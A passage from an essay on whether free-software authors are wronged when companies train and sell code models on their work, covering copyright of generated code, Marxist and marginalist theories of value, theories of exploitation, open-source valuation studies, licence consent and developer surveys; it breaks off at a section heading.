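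Clark Asay, a law professor at Brigham Young University, discusses the consequences for free software in *Artificial Code*. A copyleft licence works only because of copyright. If nobody owns a copyright in the code, nobody needs permission to copy it, and the licence's conditions have no force. The attribution requirements in permissive licences depend on copyright too. The MIT licence that Blanchard first put on the chardet rewrite may have had little to apply to, since Claude wrote the code.

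Suppose a GPL project has 10,000 lines, of which its maintainers wrote 2,000 and an agent wrote 8,000 from short prompts. A company that takes the whole program must still follow the GPL because of the 2,000 lines. If it takes only the generated part, it may be free to use that part in a closed-source product. It might still hold back, because projects seldom record who or what wrote each line, and a court could find that the maintainers had shaped the generated code enough to own some of it. But Daniotti et al.'s estimate of how much code AI writes suggests that a large share of code has this uncertain legal status.

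Companies that keep their source code secret have the same gap in their copyright, but it matters less to them. They can keep generated code on their own servers and rely on trade-secret law, which applies regardless of who wrote the code. A free-software project has to publish its source, so it can't rely on trade-secret law. It could ask users to agree to a contract, but a contract binds only the people who accept it, and someone who gets the code from a third party may never have accepted it.

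Generated code can infringe someone else's copyright even if it has no copyright of its own. If the agent's 8,000 lines include a function memorised from another GPL project, that function's author can enforce her licence against everyone who distributes it, including the maintainers who thought the agent's code was new.

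## Does the value of code come from the labour of writing it?

Copyright doesn't reward effort, but many people feel that an author's effort creates a debt whatever the law says. Applied to code models, the feeling can become an argument:

1. Code gets its value from the labour of the people who write it.
2. A model trained on free software draws on that value whenever it produces code.
3. The company that sells the model pays the authors of that software nothing.
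4. Therefore the company profits from the authors' unpaid labour.

The second and third premises are roughly true. The first is a version of the labour theory of value, which Adam Smith and David Ricardo developed and Karl Marx turned into a theory of exploitation. That premise is probably false, and even Marx's version of the theory wouldn't support the conclusion. The programmers may still have a good complaint against AI companies, but they need to base it on something other than the hours they put in.

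### Labour and price in Smith, Ricardo and Marx

In "Of the Component Parts of the Price of Commodities", a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith imagined a nation of hunters who usually take twice as long to kill a beaver as to kill a deer. One beaver should then trade for two deer. He allowed that the product of one hour's unusually hard or skilled work might trade for that of two hours' ordinary work. But he thought labour alone set the rate of exchange in an "early and rude" state of society, before anyone owned land or a stock of tools and materials. Once some people own these, the price of most goods must also cover profit and rent.

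Ricardo, in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), relied on labour much more heavily. He held that goods exchange in proportion to the labour needed to produce them, whatever the workers are paid. He excluded goods whose supply labour can't increase, such as rare statues and old coins, whose price depends on scarcity alone. He also counted the labour of making tools. If a hunter needs a weapon to kill a beaver, the beaver's value includes some of the labour of making the weapon, and that share is smaller the longer the weapon lasts.

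The second premise is most plausible in these terms. Free software would be part of the equipment a model uses to write code, so some of its authors' labour would pass into each answer. The amount would be very small because one model gives so many answers. If the training code took a billion hours to write and the model answered ten billion requests, each answer would contain six minutes of labour from all the authors combined.

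In the opening section of *Capital Volume One* (1867), *The Two Factors of a Commodity*, Marx ties a good's value to socially necessary labour time, the time it takes to make the good under normal conditions with the average skill and intensity of the day. If value came from the hours a worker actually spent, a lazy or clumsy worker would make more valuable goods. His example is the power loom, which probably halved the labour of weaving yarn into cloth in England. Hand-loom weavers still took as long as before, but an hour of their work now counted as half an hour, and their cloth lost half its value.

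In Marx's theory, hired workers do unpaid labour. In his example, a capitalist pays a spinner three shillings for a day's work, enough to buy the day's necessities, which take six hours of labour to produce. In six hours the spinner turns ten pounds of cotton into yarn. The cotton cost ten shillings and the wear on the spindle two, and the spinning adds three, so the yarn is worth fifteen shillings, which is what the capitalist spent. But the capitalist has bought the whole day. If the spinner works for twelve hours, the capitalist spends 27 shillings (20 on cotton, four on wear and the same three on wages) and gets yarn worth 30. Marx calls the extra three shillings surplus value, and it comes from the spinner's six unpaid hours.

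### Free software in Marx's own terms

Most free software has no value in Marx's sense, because its authors don't make it for sale. His theory of value covers only commodities, and a thing can be useful and take hard work to make without being one. Friedrich Engels added a remark to *The Two Factors of a Commodity* that even the corn a medieval peasant handed over to his lord wasn't a commodity, because no exchange took place. By this standard, dateutil has no value, though it is useful to many people. Programs whose authors also sell a commercial licence are an exception.

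A defender of the argument could reply that the model's answers are for sale, and that the programmers' labour goes into them as cotton goes into yarn. Marx says in *Capital Volume 1* that materials and tools pass their value on to the product. But they pass on only their current value, and a new method of production can destroy most of it.

Suppose a library took 1,000 hours to write, and a programmer with a code assistant can now remake it in 50, including checking. Once that becomes the normal way to work, the library represents 50 hours of labour, plus a small share of the labour that went into the assistant and the computers it runs on. The other 950 hours no longer count, just as half of each weaver's hour stopped counting. Real cases may be close to this, since the chardet rewrite took five days and its maintainer would have expected it to take months.

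Under Marx's theory, the authors' work can lose value because of a machine that learned from it. This seems unfair, as it would to weavers who had helped to build the power loom, but the authors can't recover the lost hours by counting them as part of the model. In one of Marx's examples, a capitalist uses a gold spindle as an indulgence, and only the labour of making a steel one counts towards the yarn's value, because a steel one would have done. In the same way, if assistants could remake all the training code in a twentieth of the time, the six minutes of labour in each answer would shrink to 18 seconds.

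Even without AI, the ease of copying software also makes it hard to explain its value by labour. Copying a software library takes almost no labour, whereas making another yard of cloth takes nearly as much as the last one did. A Marxist could divide the original labour among all the copies, but if a library took 1,000 hours to write and there are 100,000 copies, each copy represents only 36 seconds of labour.

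The authors also never worked for the AI company. In Marx's terms, the company gets its surplus value from the people it employs, such as the engineers who build the model. Many programmers write free software as part of a paid job, and if anyone extracted surplus value from that work, it was their own employer. An AI company that trains on the software benefits from a useful input without paying for it, but that benefit isn't what Marx meant by surplus value.

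The four-step argument fails as an application of Marx's theory of value, but that doesn't show the company has done nothing wrong. Marx also wrote about wealth that people take by other means. He plainly thought that lords exploited peasants, even though the peasant's corn wasn't a commodity and the lord paid no wage for it.

### Training as enclosure

Marx thought that capitalism could begin only after most people had lost the means of making their own living. He called this process primitive accumulation and defined it as "divorcing the producer from the means of production". His main example is England, where landowners fenced off land that villagers had farmed and grazed in common, and the villagers had to look for paid work instead.

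The Marxist Substack essay *Marx: The Social Character of Labour* applies Marx's idea of the "general intellect", a society's accumulated science, skill and knowledge, to AI training. It describes the web as an archive of this knowledge. It argues that AI companies collect the knowledge as if it were a free gift of nature, then turn it into a private asset through training. The essay is inconsistent about what the companies take. It first describes this as social wealth, "not just surplus-value", but later as surplus value. The first description is easier to defend, because nobody hired the public to write the web.

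*Histomat of F/OSS*, by the free-software developer Hong Minhee, takes its title from historical materialism, Marx's theory that technology and economic conditions drive social change. Hong disagrees with developers who want to block AI companies' crawlers and leave GitHub, partly because the biggest companies already have the code. Hong is happy for models to train on it, but objects that the resulting models are proprietary, so that what millions of people made together becomes a few companies' property.

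In Hong's history of free software, companies keep finding new ways to take without sharing, and developers respond with new licences. Version 2 of the GPL (1991) dealt with companies that passed on programs without the source code, though version 1 had already done so in 1989. Version 3 (2007) dealt with devices, such as TiVo's video recorders, that blocked changed versions of their software. The Affero GPL dealt with companies that ran programs on their own servers and so never distributed them.

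Hong would treat training as the next loophole. A new licence would let anyone train on the code if they published the resulting model's parameters and documented its training data. Anyone who fine-tuned the model would have the same duties, and offering it over a network would count as distributing it. Hong concedes that proving which code a company trained on would be harder than proving that a program contains someone's source code. A bigger obstacle is that a company doesn't need a licence if training is fair use.

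Hong calls the training loophole exploitation in the classic sense, "value extraction without reciprocation". This isn't Marx's sense, and the definition is far too broad, because every free licence lets people use a program without giving anything back. The proposed remedy makes more sense. It would give the code's authors access to the models rather than pay them for their hours, which fits a complaint about who owns the models.

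Enclosure is a poor description of what happened to the code. A villager who lost the common could no longer graze a cow on it, whereas dateutil's authors still have every line they wrote, and so does everyone else. The comparison would fit better if programmers came to depend on models they couldn't own. A programmer with a laptop and a free compiler owns most of what she needs for her work. If employers start to expect the speed made possible by a model that runs only in a company's data centre, she will have to rent part of her means of production, and the model's owner can raise the rent. Models that anyone can download, such as StarCoder2, reduce this risk as long as they are good enough and she can afford to run them.

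### Why copies of code are free

Most economists since the 1870s have explained prices without the labour theory of value. William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras independently argued that the price of a good depends on what people would gain from one more unit of it, the marginal unit. Smith had observed, in a passage that Ricardo quotes, that water is indispensable and costs almost nothing, while gold is much less useful and very expensive. The marginalists explained that people choose between additional amounts of each, rather than between all the world's water and all its gold. People who have plenty of water gain little from another bucket, but gold is scarce enough that another ounce is still worth a lot to somebody. On this account, labour affects prices by limiting how much of a good people supply, but it doesn't itself give the good value.

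Code is a non-rival good, which means one person can use it without leaving less for others. The first copy of a library may take years of work, but the next costs practically nothing to make. If anyone may copy it, competition pushes the price of a copy close to zero. A company that sells access to a model also needs chips, electricity and engineers, and using these does leave less for others. Those who supply them can therefore charge for them, and they receive most of the income from the model.

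Competition also weakens the conclusion that companies profit from the authors' labour. Suppose three companies train equally good models on the same free code. None of them can add a charge for the code, because a rival would undercut it. Most of the benefit of the free code would then go to customers as lower prices. A company can keep more of that benefit when it has fewer serious competitors.

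But this explanation doesn't make the outcome natural or fair. A model's parameters are non-rival too, and a company could let the whole world copy them at almost no cost. It can charge for a closed model because it keeps the parameters secret. Free-software authors could have kept their source code secret too, as many companies do. Income goes to people who can withhold something, and these authors chose not to. That explains why dateutil earns nothing per copy, but it doesn't settle whether its authors deserve anything.

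The low price of existing code doesn't apply to code that nobody has written yet. A maintainer who spends Saturday fixing dateutil can't spend that day on something else, so her time is scarce even though the library isn't. A marginalist therefore has good reason to pay for her next correction, however much work the last one took.

### Exploitation without the labour theory

Jacobin's *Karl Marx Was Right* (2022) acknowledges that most economists, including many committed Marxists, now reject the labour theory of value. The theory still has defenders, including the economist Duncan Foley, whom Jacobin interviewed for *Defending the Labor Theory of Value* (2025). But the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in 1979 that a charge of exploitation had never depended on it.

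*More on Exploitation and the Labour Theory of Value* (Cohen 1983) restates the argument in reply to a critic, Nancy Holmstrom. It first distinguishes two claims that Marxists often confuse. Cohen uses "the popular doctrine" for the claim that labour creates value, so a good's value depends on the labour people spent on it. In the strict doctrine, its value depends on the labour people would need to make such a good now, however much was spent in the past. Only the strict doctrine is the labour theory proper, and it contradicts the popular one. If 50 hours would now be enough to write the library, the 1,000 hours its authors spent can't determine its value. The argument at the start of this section relies on the popular doctrine, which Marx's own theory rules out.

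Cohen also thought that creating value was irrelevant to exploitation. If people's desire for a good gave it its value, nobody would conclude that those people were exploited unless they got the good for free. Cohen thought the relevant fact was that workers make the product, which is obvious and requires no theory of prices. His "Plain Argument" is that capitalists exploit workers because they receive part of what the workers' product is worth.

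He never thought this was enough by itself. In 1979 he added that workers have no choice but to work for capitalists, because they own nothing. By 1983 he had decided that the crucial question was whether the two sides had started from a fair position. Capitalists can make a profit from hiring people because they own the machines and the workers don't. That profit is exploitation unless the capitalists are entitled to the machines, in which case they may charge for their use.

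The Plain Argument can be adapted to code models. Free-software authors wrote code that helps to make a model useful, and the company receives part of the model's value while the authors receive none. This argument is more promising than the labour-value argument because it would still hold however far the cost of rewriting the code fell. However, engineers, chip makers and everyone else whose work went into the training data also helped to make the product, so the argument could give free-software authors a claim to at most a share.

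The unfairness would also have to come from something other than labour. Cohen's workers accept low wages because they have no machines of their own. Free software authors received no offer from the AI company. They published their code for everyone on terms they had chosen, often long before code models existed. To show that training was unfair, they would have to show that those terms didn't cover it, or that the company had no right to rely on them. That argument is about consent and rights, as is Locke's claim that people own what they work on, and it depends little on how many hours they worked.

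In *Creative Labor and Platform Capitalism* (2026), the law professor Xiyin Tang also judges exploitation by bargaining power rather than effort. Tang rejects the "folk sense" of labour as hard work that deserves pay, and compares people who make a living on YouTube and similar sites to Uber drivers. Both depend on a platform whose rules they can't negotiate. Free-software authors fit this description less well, because few of them rely on an AI company for their income.

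The economist John Roemer showed that exploitation doesn't require wages either. Schweickart (1993) writes in *A Democratic Theory of Economic Exploitation Dialectically Developed* that Roemer's work in 1982 decisively changed the debate, first by restating Marx's idea of exploitation without the labour theory of value and then by offering an alternative based on property. Roemer (1982) contrasts the two approaches in *Property relations vs. surplus value in Marxian exploitation*.

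In an invented village, everyone needs one sack of corn a week, which takes three days to grow by hand or one day with a plough. One family owns all the ploughs and lends each one out for a sack a week. A borrower works two days, grows two sacks, keeps one and gives the family the other. Nobody earns a wage, and every borrower is better off than without a plough, but the family eats without working. In Roemer's test, a group is exploited if it would do better by leaving with an equal share of society's property, and the people it left behind would do worse. The borrowers are exploited by this test, because with their share of the ploughs they would each work one day instead of two, and the family would have to start working.

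Free-software authors would probably pass Roemer's test. If they left with their code and an equal share of the world's computing power, they could train their own model, and the owners of AI companies would be poorer. But almost anyone with less than an equal share of property would also pass, including people who have never written code. The test therefore supports a complaint about who owns the data centres, but it gives the authors no special claim for having supplied the code. If they left with only their code, they might be worse off, because they would lose the use of the models.

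### Four billion dollars or nine trillion

Economists can't value free software by multiplying its price by the number of copies sold, because the price is usually zero and nobody counts the copies. Nagle, in *Crowdsourced Digital Goods and Firm Productivity*, points out that standard productivity measures miss such goods for this reason. In *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), which the Linux Foundation sponsored, he worked with Manuel Hoffmann and Yanuo Zhou to estimate replacement cost instead, which is what people would have to spend to write the software again.

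*The $9 Trillion Value Of Open Source* uses two lists of widely used packages. According to The Decoder, one covers free code that companies build into their products, and the other covers code that visitors to company websites use directly. The second list comes from a service that checks about nine million sites, according to the paper, and only 18 packages appear on both lists. The researchers counted each package's lines of code, converted lines into working time with a standard model called COCOMO II, and converted the time into money with wage data.

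With its usual settings, COCOMO II estimates the work in person-months as

2.94 × (thousands of lines)^1.10

By the model's estimate, a library of 2,100 lines takes about 6.6 person-months, or roughly 1,000 hours at 152 hours a month. Because the exponent is slightly above 1, a program twice as long takes slightly more than twice the work.

The researchers added up the cost of writing every package once and got $4.15 billion. They then multiplied each package's cost by the number of companies that use it, which gave $8.8 trillion, the cost if every company had to write its own version. The second total is about 2,100 times the first, mostly because of the number of users. If the 1,000-hour library costs $50,000 to write and 2,000 companies use it, it adds $50,000 to the first total and $100 million to the second.

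Smith had already described both ideas in the passage on "toil and trouble" that Ricardo quotes. A thing costs someone who wants it the trouble of getting it, and its worth to someone who has it is the trouble it saves. The $4.15 billion is the trouble of producing the code once, and the $8.8 trillion is the trouble it saves everyone who uses it. Neither figure requires the labour theory of value, because the researchers used labour to estimate a cost, not to explain what makes code valuable.

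The best-known summary of the study is that companies would have to spend 3.5 times more on software if open source didn't exist. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, explains how the researchers calculated this. Companies spent $3.4 trillion on software in 2020, and adding $8.8 trillion makes $12.2 trillion. By these rounded figures, companies would spend 3.6 times as much as they do now, which is only 2.6 times more.

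Whitacre's main objection is that companies wouldn't all write their own versions. Some firm would write each package once and sell it to the rest. An appendix to the study covers this possibility, and he reads its estimate as only $177 million, though he isn't certain he has understood it. That figure seems much too low for the customers' total bill, because nobody would spend $4.15 billion rewriting the code to sell it for $177 million. But his objection doesn't depend on that figure. If the sellers merely recovered the $4.15 billion, companies' software spending would rise by about 0.1 per cent.

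The amount companies would pay probably lies between the two totals. Sellers with no competition could charge far more than their costs, but no customer would pay more for a package than it would cost to write its own, and many would do without some packages. The $8.8 trillion is therefore closer to a ceiling on what companies would pay than to an estimate of it. It is an even worse measure of what the developers are owed. Heise online's *Harvard study* reports that about 3,000 developers account for some 95 per cent of it, which would come to an average of nearly $2.8 billion each.

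*A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024) notes that counting lines of code leaves out maintenance and non-technical work, such as organising contributors. Counting lines also favours wordy programmers. COCOMO II assumes a normal working pace, so a slow author, like Marx's idle worker, gains nothing. But an author who uses 200 lines where 50 would do gets more than four times the credit.

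### What happens when rewriting gets cheap?

If rewriting any piece of software with code assistants took a twentieth of the work, as in the library example, both of the study's totals would also fall to a twentieth (ignoring the cost of the assistants).

| | By hand | With an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the library once | 1,000 hours | 50 hours |
| 2,000 companies each writing their own | 2 million hours | 100,000 hours |
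| Writing all the study's packages once | $4.15 billion | $208 million |
| Every company replacing what it uses | $8.8 trillion | $440 billion |

If a better tool cut the cost of rewriting the software by 95 per cent, the software would be as useful as before. Replacement cost is therefore a poor measure of how much people benefit from it. It is also a poor measure of what anyone owes the authors, unless their claim shrinks by the same proportion.

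AI should affect the two estimates differently, because they describe different situations. In a summary that Whitacre quotes, Nagle says that the lower figure assumes open source still exists but someone has deleted the most widely used packages. An assistant trained before the deletion could help restore them, which would lower the cost. The higher figure assumes that open source never existed, so nobody could have trained today's assistants on it, and companies might still have to write most of their software by hand. The $440 billion in the table is therefore too low as an answer to the study's question, although nobody knows by how much.

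Making code easier to rewrite could even increase the total amount of work. If 2,000 companies each spend 50 hours on their own version of the library, together they spend a hundred times as long as it took to write the original, and each company has to find and fix its own faults. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on coding agents and the economics of software, notes that available code is never a finished solution for every customer, because someone has to choose it, adapt it, check it and keep it working. A vendor that offers updates, support and compatibility with other systems may therefore keep its customers even when they could rebuild the product cheaply. Maintainers of free software provide some of the same things, mostly without charge.

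Authors who sell licences will find it harder to charge for the code alone. A company that had to spend $50,000 to replace the library, at $50 an hour, might have paid $20,000 for a commercial licence. Once an assistant cuts the replacement cost to $2,500, the company has little reason to pay more than that for a licence, even if the assistant learned to write such libraries partly from this one.

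## Are free-software authors wronged when companies sell models trained on their code?

If hours of work don't create a debt, free-software authors need other grounds for complaint. They could say that they own the code, that the companies take unfair advantage of them, that the companies don't contribute their share to a joint effort, that nobody agreed to training, or that models deprive them of credit. Training alone probably doesn't wrong authors who chose a permissive licence, though a company does wrong them if its model reproduces their code without their names. Authors who chose copyleft have a better case against companies that sell closed models, because they offered their code on condition that others would share too.

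### Property and the commons

John Locke argued in *Of Property*, a chapter of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), that people own their bodies and therefore their labour. In his view, nature belongs to everyone in common, but someone who gathers acorns under an oak has mixed his labour with them, and that makes them his. Locke added a condition, now called the Lockean proviso, that there must be "enough, and as good" left for others.

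Locke's argument that people own what they make with their labor seems to suit software better than land. Fencing a field leaves less land for everyone else, but writing a date parser uses up nothing that others need, and nearly everything in the parser is the programmer's own work. If Locke is right that people own the acorns they gather, dateutil's authors had a strong claim to own dateutil.

It doesn't follow that dateutil's authors own part of a model trained on their code. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asked why people who mix what they own with what they don't own should gain the second rather than lose the first. If he poured a can of tomato juice into the sea and it spread evenly through the water, would he own the sea, or would he have wasted his juice? *Some Problems in Locke's Theory of Private Property* replies that tomato juice isn't labour and that Locke's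 "mixing" has nothing to do with molecules. That reply may defend the acorn gatherer's claim to the acorns, but it does little for dateutil's authors, whose code is a minute part of any model's training data.

Free-software authors could object that they didn't put their code into the model; a company did. Someone who tips your tomato juice into his soup has wronged you, even if you don't come to own the soup. But you would have lost your juice, whereas the authors still have their code, and their licence invited people to take copies.

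Nozick also asked why people who work on an object should own all of it rather than just the value their labour adds, though he thought nobody had devised a workable scheme for assigning ownership by added value. For a code model, such a scheme would give most authors almost nothing, because the model could have learned much the same from other projects.

Companies can use Locke's argument too. He wrote that nobody is injured when another man takes a long drink from a river, since the whole river remains. Training likewise takes nothing out of a repository. Nozick held that Locke's proviso doesn't protect sellers from new competitors. In one of his examples, a medical researcher makes a drug from chemicals that anyone can get and sells it only on his own terms. The researcher leaves nobody worse off than if he had never made the drug. By the same reasoning, a company may keep its model closed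 and charge for it.

However, free software isn't wild nature. Locke treated English common land separately, because it was common "by compact", meaning by agreement under the law of the land. A villager with rights on such a common owned the turf his servant cut there and didn't need anyone's permission. But he couldn't fence off any part of the common without the consent of all the other commoners.

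Free-software licences let others use code on terms its authors set, but only copyleft licences forbid distributing closed versions. Locke's argument about property gives authors a right to set such terms, but it doesn't settle whether the terms extend to a model trained on the code.

### Unfair advantage

Alan Wertheimer developed an account of exploitation that doesn't depend on Marx. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation*, he and Matt Zwolinski define exploiting people as taking unfair advantage of them. The exploiter must gain, and the result must be unfair to the other side. The way the two sides reached that result is usually wrong too, for example because it involved threats or fraud.

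People can benefit from a deal and still be exploited. After a blizzard, a shop raises the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $30. A customer who badly needs one is better off paying $30 than going without, but she may still have a complaint, because the shop could have charged her the normal price. An AI company therefore can't answer the charge of exploitation just by pointing out that many free-software authors use and like code assistants. It also has to show that the gains are divided fairly.

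Wertheimer and Zwolinski know of no fully satisfactory test of fairness, but they find it promising to ask what each side would get in a competitive market where everyone was well informed. Suppose a million people wrote the free software in a company's training data, and that software adds $1 billion to the company's profits. If they bargained together, they could demand up to $1,000 each, but an author bargaining alone could demand almost nothing, because the company would lose almost nothing by leaving her code out. In a competitive market authors would bargain alone, so this test favours the company.

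The philosopher Joel Feinberg described a driver in thick fog who follows the taillights of the car in front. He benefits from the other driver without harming her, and Feinberg called this harmless parasitism. Training on public code can be like that, but only if it doesn't harm the programmers who wrote the code.

AI companies often impose costs on the sites they take data from. In *Wait, not like that*, Molly White describes how their crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, overload the servers behind Wikipedia. Wikipedia's hosts have to pay for the extra bandwidth and for engineers to manage the traffic. White says the same happens to other sites that host freely licensed material. A free-software project whose server slows to a halt under this traffic has a good complaint against the company responsible, whether or not training on its code is exploitation.

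Wertheimer and Zwolinski also think it would be odd to accuse a hospital of exploiting its volunteers merely because it doesn't pay them. Authors who chose the MIT licence are in a similar position, since they gave their code away on terms that let companies sell products containing it. But if the hospital secretly hired its volunteers out to a private clinic, they could fairly say they hadn't agreed to that, and some authors feel the same way about companies training models on their code.

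A company might reply that it had the right to ignore free software, so using it can't be worse than ignoring it. Wertheimer and Zwolinski discuss a general form of this argument, the "non-worseness claim", which applies only if both sides gain, both consent and nobody else suffers. Many free-software authors deny that they consented, and some deny that they gain, so a company can't use the argument until it has answered them.

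### Fair play

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed in 1955 that when people run a joint enterprise by rules that restrict them all, those who follow the rules have a right to expect others who benefit to follow them too. John Rawls called this the duty of fair play. Philosophers mostly use the principle to explain why citizens should obey the law, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* describes. It seems to fit free software at least as well.

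In his objection, Nozick imagined a neighbourhood of 365 people, some of whom set up a loudspeaker system and assign every resident one day a year to play records, read the news and tell stories on it. You have sometimes enjoyed listening, but you never agreed to take part. Nozick thought you had no duty to give up your day when it came, because people can't put you in their debt by giving you things you didn't ask for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* also recounts this example.

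A. John Simmons, a critic of the fair-play argument, distinguishes between receiving a benefit and accepting it. Residents can hardly avoid hearing a neighborhood loudspeaker, but OpenAI deliberately collected Python files from 54 million repositories. Companies like OpenAI know that other people's cooperation produced the code, and they evidently think it worth having, so they have accepted the benefit even by Simmons's standard.

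The companies can more plausibly reply that they have kept the rules. Under Hart's principle, beneficiaries must accept the same restrictions as everyone else, and free licences don't require users to contribute anything. Many programmers install dateutil without sending its maintainers a correction, and few people would call them cheats. A company breaks a permissive project's main rule if its model repeats the code without the required notice, but otherwise it owes no more than any other user.

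Each contributor to a copyleft project gives up the chance to sell a closed version of the shared program, on the understanding that the others will do the same. A company that uses their work to build a closed model benefits from that restraint without accepting the same restriction. The company can answer that a model isn't a version of the program, and that a person who had studied the same code would also be free to write closed software.

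That answer is convincing when a model uses techniques it could have learned from a hundred projects. It is weaker when the model writes a replacement for a particular copyleft program so that companies can avoid sharing their changes. Human readers posed little threat to copyleft, partly because rewriting a program took them so long. Armin Ronacher (2026) points out in *AI And The Ship of Theseus* that the GPL depends on "friction" as well as on copyright. If fair play covers a rule's purpose as well as its wording, contributors to the original program have a reasonable complaint.

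Simmons also doubts that a modern state is a joint enterprise, because it is too large and impersonal. Free software as a whole may also be too large and impersonal, since most of its authors have never heard of one another. A single project with its own contributors and licence fits Hart's description better, so any duty of fair play is probably owed to particular projects rather than to "the community".

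### Does an old licence cover a new use?

The MIT, BSD and GPL licences are older than code models. The MIT licence lets anyone "deal in the Software without restriction" as long as they keep the notice. A permission that broad normally covers uses nobody foresaw. An author who released a library in 1995 wasn't thinking of smartphones, but a phone maker who includes it now doesn't wrong her. People build on free code because they trust that the author can't later withdraw permission for uses she dislikes.

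Some authors think training is too different from earlier uses for that permission to count. *What Makes Code Generation Ethically Sourced?* (2025) reports a survey that included people who had removed their code from The Stack, the BigCode project's dataset. One of them wrote that companies should train only on code that developers had volunteered, and that this should apply even to MIT-licensed code released "before the proliferation of LLMs" (large language models). The paper notes that researchers who collect stem cells or voice recordings normally ask people first.

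The comparison has some force. A phone maker uses a programmer's library as a library, but an AI company uses it to build something that can do part of her job, and she might well have wanted to know about that before she chose a licence. But a cell donor answers a particular researcher's request, while a programmer who publishes under the MIT licence makes an offer to everyone, so it is hard to say that a company wrongs her by accepting the offer as she wrote it. Letting her opt out is still decent, and it is a small burden on the company. The objection also weakens with each new release, because anyone who publishes code under the MIT licence in 2026 knows that companies will probably train on it.

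*The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (2023) argues that training on copyleft code goes against the will of some authors, who cared enough about sharing to add a legal clause to protect it. A rival who writes a competing program from scratch may also go against an author's wishes without wronging them. But a company that relies on the licence to train on copyleft code must accept its conditions. If it relies on fair use instead, it is acting without the authors' consent and can't cite their generosity in its defence.

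BigCode sought a compromise. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) describes a tool, "Am I in The Stack", that lets developers check whether the dataset includes their repositories and ask for their removal. Some developers who opted out said BigCode should have asked them first. Opting out also doesn't remove every copy of their code, because free licences let others keep copies in their own repositories, and those copies are hard to find.

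### What developers say about training

Surveys show disagreement, but they give only a rough idea of what free-software authors want. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* reports that most participants in its survey felt neutral or positive about models training on their permissively licensed code. BigCode was asking about its own practice, so a more independent survey would be stronger evidence.

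The survey in *What Makes Code Generation Ethically Sourced?* had only 32 usable responses, 21 of them from researchers. Asked to define ethically sourced code generation in their own words, 15 people mentioned licensing or copyright, six mentioned consent, and only three mentioned paying the people who wrote the training data. Twenty-two thought no existing model met the definition, but two said they didn't care about the sources as long as the code worked. The survey probably overstates how much developers care about sourcing, because the organisers specially invited people who had opted out of The Stack, and these people were more than three times as likely to respond as the others.

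*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 31 per cent of AI practitioners, but only 4 per cent of the public, favoured letting companies train on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent. The paper suggests that practitioners may have a conflict of interest, since many have very well-paid jobs in the field. The question covered all public data, and people may feel differently about code whose authors invited others to reuse it.

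In a larger survey, Stalnaker and colleagues asked 574 developers about the law and ethics of AI tools. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) summarizes their opinions on the legal issues as widely varied. None of these surveys is as useful here as one that sampled authors at random from public repositories and reported results separately for those who use permissive and copyleft licenses would be.

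### Reputation as pay

Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole argued in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002) that skilled programmers who write software without pay get much of their reward later. Good public work can lead to job offers or money from investors, and it earns the respect of other programmers. This incentive is stronger when the right people can see the work, when effort makes a clear difference to the result, and when the result reveals the programmer's talent. Free software does well on all three counts because outsiders can see who wrote what and how well they did it, which is much harder with a company's secret code.

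These rewards depend on attribution. A programmer who gets her date parser from a model can't recommend, hire or thank the people whose work it draws on. Authors who chose a permissive licence also asked only that copies of their code keep the copyright notice. A company whose model repeats their code without the notice fails to meet that small request.

Authors' loss of reputation is easy to exaggerate. Few people who install a library read its licence file, and those who only learn from the code have never owed anyone credit. Maintainers of well-known projects get most of their reputation from running the project, which they can go on doing. People who write small libraries probably lose more, because a programmer who would once have found their work by searching may now never hear of it.

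It is also unclear how a model could properly credit the programmers whose code it was trained on. In February 2026, developers of Debian, a free operating system, were discussing whether to allow AI-assisted contributions. Jonathan Carter agreed with colleagues that language models are in many ways "mass plagiarism tools", though he had recently learned a neater way to write a loop from one. Jonathan Dowland (2026), in *Re: GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions*, wondered whether he could accept a model trained only on software with compatible licences, such as the GPL. The model's developers would credit everyone who wrote the training code collectively, and all its output would be under the GPL.

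Dowland's model would be more faithful to copyleft than any closed one, but it would do little for anyone's reputation, because an employer learns little about a programmer from seeing her name in a list of millions. Credit rewards a programmer only when it connects her to a particular piece of work. A company could make that connection when the output closely matches one project, but not when it draws on thousands.

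### Does it matter to readers that a person wrote the code?

If programmers thought less of code because AI had helped to write it, human authors would have an advantage that models couldn't take away. Several experiments have tested whether they do by showing people identical code with different labels.

Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, had 1,026 engineers review a piece of Python that another engineer had supposedly written with or without AI. Reviewers rated that engineer's competence 9 per cent lower if they believed AI had helped. Çıtak (2025), in *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*, reports that the average rating fell from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale, and about twice as far for women as for men. The whole drop came from reviewers who didn't use the company's AI assistant. The label made no significant difference to ratings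 of the code itself.

The penalty may disappear as AI becomes ordinary. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment, run in late 2025 with 447 Microsoft engineers, almost all of whom used AI to write code. Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code, randomly labelled with the author's rank and whether the author had used AI. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the author or the code. The experiment was large enough to rule out a penalty as big as the one Acar and colleagues found, although some engineers may not have noticed the label, which was part of a short message above the code.

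Both experiments described a person who had used AI as a tool. Reviewers may be harsher when a machine is the only author. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) lists a brain-imaging study of 37 students, from before language models, that labelled code changes as the work of a person or a machine. Butler and colleagues report that the students rejected changes labelled "machine" more often.

These results give human authors little reason to expect a premium. In the first experiment, reviewers thought less of the person who used AI but not of the code, and at Microsoft they thought no less of either. This is consistent with people valuing code for what it does rather than for the effort behind it.

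Rank did affect ratings at Microsoft, where reviewers rated both the code and its author more highly when the label said a senior engineer had written it than when it named a junior. This fits Lerner and Tirole's view that standing is worth having. It also shows that credit is an unreliable reward, because people with an established name get more of it for the same work.

### Permissive and copyleft authors

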